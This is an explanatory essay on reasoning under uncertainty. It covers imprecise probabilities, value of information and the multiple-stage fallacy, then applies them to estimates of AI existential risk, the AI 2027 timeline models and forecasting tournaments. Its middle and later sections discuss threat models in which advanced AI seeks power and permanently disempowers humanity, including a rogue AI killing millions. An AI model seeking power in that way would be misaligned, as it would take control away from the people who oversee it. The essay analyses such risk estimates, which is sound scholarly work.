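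For repeated bets, preferring the known urn can be sensible. Suppose you bet on red 100 times, returning the ball after each draw. You will nearly always win between 40 and 60 times with the known urn, but you could win every time or never with the unknown one. If every mixture is equally likely, the expected winnings are the same, but a person who can't afford a bad result has good reason to avoid the unknown urn.

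### A range instead of a number

Someone who says "between 10% and 80%" may be summarising a curve like the visitor's, in which case the average of the curve is still their single best number. Or they may be declining to choose any number inside the range. Philosophers call this second attitude an *imprecise probability*, and usually represent it as a set of probabilities without weights.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a good example of when imprecision is tempting. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. What is the chance that the next object is toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags, and no symmetry to appeal to as there is with a coin. Figures such as 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary. Many philosophers say that the right response to evidence like this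 is a range of probabilities, and that even a computer with unlimited power should not pick a single figure from the same evidence.

Elga disagrees, and his argument resembles the Dutch book. He offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

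Taking both bets earns you $5 whatever the weather, so refusing both is plainly a mistake. A person who has a single probability for rain and cares only about expected winnings can't make that mistake. They will want Bet A if their probability is below 60% and Bet B if it is above 40%, and every probability meets at least one of those conditions.

Now suppose your probability of rain is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth $12.50 to you at the bottom of the range and −$5 at the top, so it seems reasonable either to take it or to leave it. The same goes for Bet B, which is worth −$7.50 at the bottom and $10 at the top. By this reasoning you may refuse both bets and give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee.

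A defender of ranges needs a rule that prevents this, and Elga rejects several. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but then you would value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, the kind of precision you were trying to avoid. You could let refusing Bet A raise your probability of rain, so that you then want Bet B, but then putting on a raincoat could also change your opinion of the weather. Or you could require people to judge the two choices as a sequence. But somebody who has turned down Bet A faces the same possible gains and losses on Bet B as somebody who was never offered Bet A. If both care only about money, Elga doesn't see how the rule can allow one of them to refuse Bet B and not the other.

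### Replies to Elga

Elga had also said that a rule called *maximin* can allow people to refuse both bets, but he conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that this was wrong. Under maximin, you judge each option by its lowest expected value across your range and take the option whose lowest value is highest. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through what happens. These are the lowest expected values when Bet B arrives:

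| | Take Bet B | Refuse Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| You took Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| You refused Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

You can work out in advance that you will take Bet B if you take Bet A, and refuse it if you refuse Bet A. Your first choice is therefore between a certain $5 and nothing, so you take both bets. Several philosophers, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defend ranges by looking ahead in this way.

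Elga answers that under maximin, people should sometimes pay to avoid information, whereas a person with a single probability never expects to lose by hearing free information. Suppose a $4 ticket pays $10 if a fair coin has landed heads, so you expect to gain $1. Your probability that it rained yesterday in some distant town is 10% to 80%. A friend who knows both results offers to tell you whether they "match", meaning either heads and rain or tails and no rain. If they match, heads is exactly as likely as rain, so your probability of heads becomes 10% to 80%. At the bottom of that range the ticket loses $3 on average, so you refuse it. If they don't match, heads is as likely as a dry day, so your probability of heads becomes 20% to 90%, and you refuse the ticket again. Either answer will make you turn down a ticket you now want, so under maximin you should pay up to $1 to keep your friend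 quiet.

Mahtani looks for an objection that covers other rules too. The replies based on looking ahead all assume you can predict what you will do about Bet B. She argues that people with imprecise probabilities will bet in an unstable way, so they can't make that prediction. She leaves open that defenders of ranges may have an answer, but expects any answer to have drawbacks.

Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, tries a different answer to Elga, treating imprecision as a kind of vagueness. Perhaps no exact number describes how strongly you expect toothpaste, just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't. One natural way to develop this is to consider every exact version of the vague belief. Each version would require you to take at least one of Elga's bets, so you should take at least one, even though nothing settles which.

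The argument started again in July 2026, when Vasco Grilo had the AI model Claude summarise Elga's paper and posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. One commenter imagined a match between two unknown teams, the Snofuls and the Fleertis. He would refuse a bet at 2 to 1 on either team, but if he knew that both bets were coming, he would take both and be sure of a profit. He saw no need for a special theory. Grilo posted a reply, also drafted by Claude, arguing that Elga's bets arrive one at a time and that the commenter was implicitly judging them as a sequence. That is true, but it seems to matter little outside philosophy, because a person who decides in advance to take both bets, and then does, gets the $5.

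Elga's conclusion also applies only to perfectly rational agents, and he doesn't say which number they should have. His view allows one such agent to say 18% about the toothpaste and another to say 91%, so it does little to support any particular guess. But ranges are arbitrary too, because someone who can't justify 45% will usually find it just as hard to justify a range of 10% to 80% over one of 5% to 85%.

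Grilo cares about the question because using ranges can change decisions about the distant future. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that people should sometimes decline to say whether one outcome is more likely than another, and that this could leave them clueless about the long-term effects of their actions. Under a rule called *maximality*, you should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in your set. Suppose a project has a 45% to 65% chance of doing some good, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is slightly negative at 45% and clearly positive at 65%, so the rule gives you no reason to prefer doing it or not doing it. With a single figure of 55%, you would go ahead. But if 55% was only the middle of a range you couldn't defend, that decision is no better founded than the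 number. DiGiovanni is right about that, but someone still has to decide whether to fund the project.

### When the difference changes a decision

The amount of evidence behind a probability doesn't affect the expected winnings from a single bet at fixed odds. It matters when a person can learn something before choosing again.

Suppose you have 100 one-dollar coins and a machine that returns either $2 or nothing for each coin. A brown machine pays out 45% of the time. A green machine is one of two that look identical, one of which pays out 90% of the time and the other never. Your first coin has a 45% chance of winning with either colour. If you can play only once, you should keep your dollar, because the expected return is 90 cents.

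If you can play for longer, the brown machine is still not worth playing, but the green one is worth a coin. If it pays out, you have the generous machine and can expect a profit of 80 cents on each of your other 99 coins. If it doesn't, the chance that you have the generous machine drops from 50% to 9%, which still justifies a second coin, but not a third if the second fails too. With this plan, you can expect to finish with about $139, even if you never play your winnings. With the brown machine, the best you can do is keep your $100. The first coin has a 45% chance of paying out in either machine, so that number alone gives you no reason to treat them differently.

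The same calculation applies to waiting. Suppose a farmer could plant an orchard that has a 50% chance of making $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $100,000, so planting now has an expected value of zero. If success depends on the soil, and a $5,000 test would show whether the soil is suitable, she should order the test. Half the time she will plant and make $100,000, and otherwise she won't plant, so her expected gain is $45,000 after the cost of the test. If success depends instead on whether there is a hard frost four years from now, no test will help and waiting gains her nothing. The *value of information* is the difference between what she can expect with the test and without it. To estimate it, she needs to know how much the test could change her 50% estimate.

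An adviser who tells her only "50%" has left out what determines what she should do next. Saying "50%, but a soil test would settle it" takes only seven more words. Lewis's 2022 post, *Terminate deliberation based on resilience, not certainty*, gives a matching rule for when to stop deliberating. The farmer who is worried about frost is still completely unsure whether the orchard will succeed, but more study won't make her any surer, so she may as well decide now.

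### Outcomes nobody has listed

The inspector's curve covers only heads and tails, so the 1,000 tosses don't help if the coin rolls down a drain. The inspector's model gave that outcome zero probability, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero because it works by multiplying. Imprecise probabilities have the same problem. Every probability in the set covers the same list of outcomes, so widening the range for rain doesn't give any probability to something that is neither rain nor dry weather.

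The usual fix is to add "something else" to the list and give it, say, 10%. That is better than giving it nothing, but the 10% is hard to use. You need to know how likely your evidence would be if "something else" were true before you can update it, and how good or bad "something else" would be before you can calculate an expected value. The collider calculation had a similar gap, because nobody could say how likely disaster was if the safety argument failed. People also tend to make the catch-all too small, as in the car experiment, where they barely raised it after the researchers removed half the list.

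Counting past surprises can help in estimating how much to allow for new ones. If six of a builder's last 20 jobs ran over for reasons she hadn't thought of, she can put the chance of another such overrun at about 30% and raise her next quote. This works because building jobs resemble each other and she knows roughly what the earlier surprises cost. It works much less well for the effects of an action over centuries, the case DiGiovanni stresses most. Many of those effects are ones nobody has thought of, and there is no record of earlier cases to show whether the surprises were good or bad on balance.

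Some choices leave room for surprises without anyone having to predict them. If the farmer leases the land for a year, she can leave if something she never imagined goes wrong, whereas if she buys it, she will have to sell it or solve the problem.

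## Estimates of AI risk built from guessed steps

There is no record of how often machines take power from the people who built them, so a probability for that has to come from judgement. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the judgement into six steps, much as Hanson had done for cryonics. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wanted the chance that AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2070. He meant an event that drastically reduces what humanity could become, whether or not everyone dies. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

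| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at work such as research or hacking | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
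| Some of these systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith reported an overall estimate of about 5%. He said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the steps, though he called that adjustment "especially unprincipled". In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

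The probabilities for the first two steps now look too low. By September 2025 Claude Code, a program that plans and carries out coding tasks, was earning more than $500 million a year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Companies plainly have an incentive to build AI that plans, and a 35% chance that highly capable planners will stay out of reach until 2070 seems much too high. Raising both steps to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives a product of 9.9%.

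Carlsmith asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He thought his steps were too loosely worded for a prediction market. He gave figures anyway because he thought they would convey his views better than a phrase like "significant risk" and help people disagree with him productively. He also had doubts about the whole argument, because it described one very specific way for the future to go and because he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, but admitted he had done so only hazily.

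His answer ranged from about 1% with low guesses for the steps to about 40% with high ones. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying six numbers turns small differences in outlook into large differences in the result. Someone who gives every step 90% gets 53%, while 70% for every step gives 12% and 50% gives 1.6%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put Trump's chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used the forecast as his main example of what he calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, which is making an event look unlikely by listing many stages and multiplying their probabilities.

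The formula is correct if every stage is necessary and each probability is estimated as if the earlier stages had already happened. Yudkowsky's main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people forget the second condition. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chance of collecting enough delegates in the spring by imagining Trump as he was in 2015, rather than as he would be after doing well in the early contests.

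A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 20% chance of being strong and an 80% chance of being weak. A strong candidate survives each of six stages 90% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. Before the race starts, the chance of surviving any particular stage is 50%, so multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. The real chance of surviving all six is

0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%

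Anyone who has survived five stages is almost certainly strong, so the right probability of surviving the sixth is 87%. People who have read about overconfidence may hesitate to give a number that high. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance. That corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, a figure that might have sounded reckless without the markets.

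Silver's miss is weak evidence against his method, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2% chance still happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's explanation of how such an estimate can go wrong is more useful than the example.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which someone overestimates the chance of an outcome by listing many separate routes to it and giving each a modest probability. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one happens. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total should be only 18%. A person who avoids extreme probabilities such as 2% will therefore make AI catastrophe look likely by listing routes to it and unlikely by listing requirements for it.

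### Where Soares and Carlsmith disagree

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accused Carlsmith of this fallacy in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to put each step near 50%, so *n* steps give an answer near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5%, which falls between these two figures, mostly reflected the form of the argument.

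Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version in his appendix. Its probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. But he had deliberately made his probabilities consistent across versions, and he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. The agreement is therefore little evidence that the number of steps didn't influence him.

Soares also tried the three-step version himself and gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. He guessed that the longer list would lower the result, and it did. His quick figures for the six steps were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. Splitting the argument lowered his answer by about a tenth, even though he was watching for the effect. That is too small an effect to explain the gap between his 69% and Carlsmith's 5%.

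Most of the gap comes from two steps: whether AI that doesn't seek power would be hard to build (90% for Soares, 40% for Carlsmith) and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into the disempowerment of humanity (95% for Soares, 40% for Carlsmith). Replacing Carlsmith's figures for those two steps with Soares's raises Carlsmith's result from 5% to 27%. The comparison is rough because Soares had a somewhat different kind of AI in mind, but it shows which questions they needed to argue about.

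Soares and Carlsmith argued about whether a disaster would provide a useful warning. Soares thought this unlikely because few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage but unable to kill everyone. He also expected people to waste any warning, as he thought they had wasted the one from COVID-19 about dangerous biological research. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he expected research bans and intense international coordination. Soares agreed that this might change minds but thought such a narrow escape unlikely. Carlsmith said he had been considering a higher figure for the step, because AI is more likely to take over completely in a world with that much damage.

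Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about how to check for bias. Carlsmith had restated his steps as reasons for optimism and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same calculation inverted, since any one of the six reasons would be enough to save humanity. He suggested instead listing things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. As an illustration, not his own view, he gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

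Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without having all three, for example if a mediocre research culture solved an easy problem. That is a good objection, but it also applies to his own list, because AI might cause a catastrophe even if some of his six steps didn't happen. A list of requirements gives too low a probability for an outcome that can happen without one of them. For this reason, Carlsmith accepted that his 5% was a lower bound. He didn't think he had left out much, since nearly every story of an AI takeover includes huge damage and human disempowerment.

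Long lists of steps are sometimes justified. Carlsmith's example was the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. All of those things have to happen for the prediction to come true, and it helps to notice that when judging the prediction as a whole.

Giving one overall figure doesn't avoid these problems either. A person who says "5%" may have forgotten a route to catastrophe or failed to imagine how the world would look after the early steps had happened. Carlsmith notes that a direct forecast can also hide how many things have to go wrong. With only two overall figures to compare, he and Soares could not have seen that they disagreed much more about the difficulty of the technical problem than about whether companies would want to build the systems. Making both kinds of estimate is a sensible check. If the steps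 give 5% and the direct guess is 30%, the person should find out why before quoting either figure.

### Average risk and typical risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. The fund estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if people built AI with general human-level abilities. One entrant used Carlsmith's steps, without the 2070 deadline, to argue that the best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AI was 1.6%.

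The entrant surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Their estimates of the overall risk mostly fell between 10% and 50%, and multiplying their answers to the individual steps gave similar results, so the figure didn't come from unusually optimistic people.

The low figure came from how the essay combined these answers. It used a method that Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler had developed for another question. The method draws a value for each step from the spread of estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. A single low value is enough to make a product small, so most of the products were small. The essay concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

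A smaller example shows why this doesn't settle how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose catastrophe requires three steps, and you don't know whether the chance of each is 10% or 90%. Both values are equally likely, and learning one tells you nothing about the others. That makes eight equally likely combinations. Imagine 1,000 worlds for each:

| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of worlds | Risk in each world | Catastrophes |
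|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,000 | 72.9% | 729 |
| Two | 3,000 | 8.1% | 243 |
| One | 3,000 | 0.9% | 27 |
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

There are 1,000 catastrophes in 8,000 worlds, so the average risk, or *mean*, is 12.5%. The *median*, which has half the worlds on each side, lies between 0.9% and 8.1% and is usually taken as the midpoint, 4.5%. The *geometric mean*, which is the eighth root of the eight risks multiplied together, is 2.7%.

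If you can't tell which world you are in, the probability of a catastrophe is the mean, 12.5%. Jaynes used the same averaging to get one probability from a spread of possible ones, and an expected value calculation should also use the mean.

The median is instead the level of risk that the true figure is as likely to exceed as to fall below. The geometric mean describes the typical order of magnitude. It is useful for summarising quantities that vary by large factors, but in this example it is not the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who planned for a 2.7% risk would expect 216 catastrophes among the 8,000 worlds, but there are 1,000.

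So even if the essay is right that we probably live in a low-risk world, 1.6% may not be the best estimate of the risk. Its most useful conclusion is that if most of the risk comes from a few dangerous worlds, research into whether we are in one of them is very valuable. The entrant recommended spending more on that research, and thought that most worthwhile efforts to reduce the risk would stay worthwhile.

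Both the low typical risk and the average depend on treating the steps as independent. If the three chances instead rise and fall together, for example because they all depend on how hard AI is to control, half the worlds have a risk of 72.9% and half have a risk of 0.1%. The average is then 36.5%, nearly three times as high as before, although the estimates for each step have not changed.

Real estimates probably lie between these cases. Soares gave high figures for every step because of a general view about how powerful and hard to control advanced AI will be. Drawing his answer for one step and an optimist's answer for the next produces a set of answers that reflects neither person's view. That may be reasonable if the steps are unrelated, but someone has to judge whether they are, and this judgement can change the average by a factor of three.

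### A curve that reaches infinity

Forecasts of *when* powerful AI will arrive use more elaborate calculations, and a guess is harder to notice in computer code than in a list of six steps. The best-known dispute is over *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Scott Alexander helped write the scenario, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The authors considered 2027 plausible but did not give it as their median date, and they published long technical appendices to support the scenario.

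One appendix estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that programs as well as an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. The estimate was based on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For an 80% success rate, the model started with a horizon of 15 minutes, which doubled after four and a half months.

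The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a version in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what this implies. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65, and so on, and the total time for *infinitely many* of them is

4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. At a constant doubling time of four and a half months, that change would have delayed any given horizon by about 13 years.

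The 10% is therefore one of the most important numbers in the model. The horizon would become infinite in seven and a half years at 5%, but in less than two years at 20%. Yet the original model kept this number fixed while varying most of its other inputs between simulations, and titotal found no explanation for the choice of 10%.

The critique also found inconsistencies that don't depend on anyone's view of the future. When the part of the model that covers AI speeding up AI research was run backwards, it implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had put the speed-up from AI tools at 3% to 30%. A second version of the model was described as fitting a curve to scores on a test called RE-Bench, but the simulation took its dates from the forecasters' own estimates. A graph that the group had shared to illustrate its forecast didn't match the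 model's typical path.

Titotal then fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. Both curves matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave a horizon of a few months and the other an infinite one. The forecast therefore depended on someone's judgement about the shape of the curve.

### What the authors kept and what they changed

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters, replied below the critique. They agreed with several of its points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that there is no good data yet on some important influences on AI progress, and that leaving those influences out doesn't make a forecast more accurate. They also thought their model was the best available and challenged others to build a better one.

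The first argument is fair, because extending METR's straight line also requires a guess that AI will not noticeably speed up its own development. The argument that the model is the best available is weaker, since the best of several poor models may still deserve very little trust. One reader said he would have been disappointed if he had taken the forecast for a simple extension of existing trends. Another thought the appendices were better understood as a check that the scenario didn't contradict known trends. That is a reasonable use for a model, but people who saw only the graphs could easily have thought the model had produced the date.

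Others defended parts of the project. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's work but said titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique too, and described having already set the chance of the accelerating curve to roughly zero when trying out the code. Anyone who doubted that curve could do the same, which is an advantage over a forecast that exists only in someone's head.

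The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, moved the median date for fully automated coding about three to five years later. The group says that improvements to the model changed its views more than new evidence did. With Lifland's central guesses, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. The new model estimated a smaller boost from AI doing AI research, which accounted for about two of those five years. The old model had ignored that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and it also contained a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. New guesses for other inputs added the last year.

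A five-year change with little new evidence shows how weakly the first model supported its date. It also shows a benefit of writing a model down, because people can find bugs in a written model but not in a hunch. Kokotajlo felt that fully automated coding was less than five years away, but he decided this intuition was probably wrong and mostly relied on the model.

The new version still relies heavily on judgement. The authors say that only some of its inputs have data behind them and call the rest "intuitive guesses". Lifland moved its date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. The results also still depend on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo reported that replacing the accelerating curve with ordinary doubling delayed his date by five years, to 2034, while ordinary doubling at the faster recent pace gave 2030.

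### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

The errors varied a good deal. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the misleading graph that the group had shared.

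The group's old and new models also differ on what would count as being on schedule. In the old model, a typical run at the scenario's pace reached an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In the new model, a run that the group adjusted by hand to the same pace reached about a year. A two-month horizon then would therefore be ahead of schedule under the old model and far behind under the new one.

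The authors also used the grades to revise the scenario's dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They made this adjustment with the new model, so the later dates depend on the guesses in that model as well as on what happened in 2025.

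## Should AI extinction forecasts guide policy?

Carlsmith's 5% was one person's estimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected estimates from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October, participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and had incentives to change each other's minds.

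Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's organisers instead offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the others' forecasts. But this means a participant can win by predicting a mistake that everyone else makes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people who enter similar contests can now easily copy the tournament's published medians.

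The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction here meant a world population below 5,000. The AI experts disagreed with each other more than with the superforecasters. A quarter of them gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

Months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants, partly for practical reasons. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the original question had faded from memory. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore only weak evidence that good arguments can't move people on this subject.

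The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, involved 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The study traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

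The tournament also asked questions that would have answers within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 of its 172 questions. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
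| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, but fast progress in AI would raise all the scores together, so this is closer to one mistake than four. They seem to have repeated that mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against another 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

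The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Accuracy on these short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried people were about long-term risk, so the scores don't help anyone choose between 3% and 0.38%.

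The errors about AI should still matter to a forecaster whose low figure depended on slow progress, and a later survey suggests how much. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by the same factor of five gives 1.9%, still below the AI experts' 3%. This adjustment is rough because the ratio comes from a question about a disaster smaller than extinction, but it suggests that the speed of AI progress doesn't account for all of the disagreement.

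### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic by pointing to past cases, deducing it from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20%. To forecast extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

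Even a large dataset can be a poor guide to events far more extreme than any it contains. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a record of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become less frequent in a regular pattern as death tolls rise. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years. But the extension covers a far greater range of death tolls than the data do, and if the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be a thousand times smaller.

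The risk of an asteroid impact is the best example of an estimate that draws on theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them estimate how often larger ones happen and how much damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

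The remaining basis for these forecasts is the forecasters' own judgement. A forecaster with a good record can ask for trust without explaining every number, but success at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting alien landings, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have practised on. Scoring doesn't help much either, because it takes many forecasts to show that someone overestimates the chances of rare events. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the tournament forecasters' explanations, they found speculation that anyone might offer. They conclude that the forecasters' hunches were no more credible than other people's.

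This argument is convincing about loss of control, but it goes too far on whether powerful AI will arrive. The experts gave the outcomes in the table two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so knowing the field apparently helps in predicting AI's arrival.

The essay's objection is also narrower than its title may suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor object only when a government uses a probability of extinction to justify public policy. They largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They don't mind academics forecasting extinction, and they accept that such forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They would even like governments to use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects.

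### Who gives the estimates

Averaging many guesses helps when people make different mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most mistakes about AI extinction are in the same direction. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and within the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

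The tournament's figures give this some support. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much an average can depend on who is surveyed. Before a Harvard event began, its audience gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in a 2023 survey averaged 16.2%, with a median of 5%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, but they also answered two years later and picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

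The researcher survey is harder to dismiss as a sample of worried people. Its organisers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

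That is good evidence that activists didn't produce the 5%. But if people who can hardly remember thinking about a subject give the same answer as everybody else, the answer may not reflect much thought. It could be one of Karnofsky's modesty probabilities.

A follow-up to the tournament shows how large this effect could be. Members of the public who gave a percentage put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. Later the organisers asked people from the same group to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal notes that at least one of these answers must be wrong by a huge factor, but the experiment doesn't show which. An employee of the institute guessed that experts would be less affected because most already had settled views.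 That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could substantially change the experts' 3% estimate.

The researcher survey's newer results have the same weakness. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that its 2024 edition, which came out in September 2026, reached 1,580 researchers. More than half gave at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because most of the researchers were academics, he uses this result to answer people who think AI companies invented the danger to promote their products. The survey answers that accusation well, because it only has to show that independent researchers are worried, but it doesn't establish whether 10% is the right number.

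### How much the definitions explain

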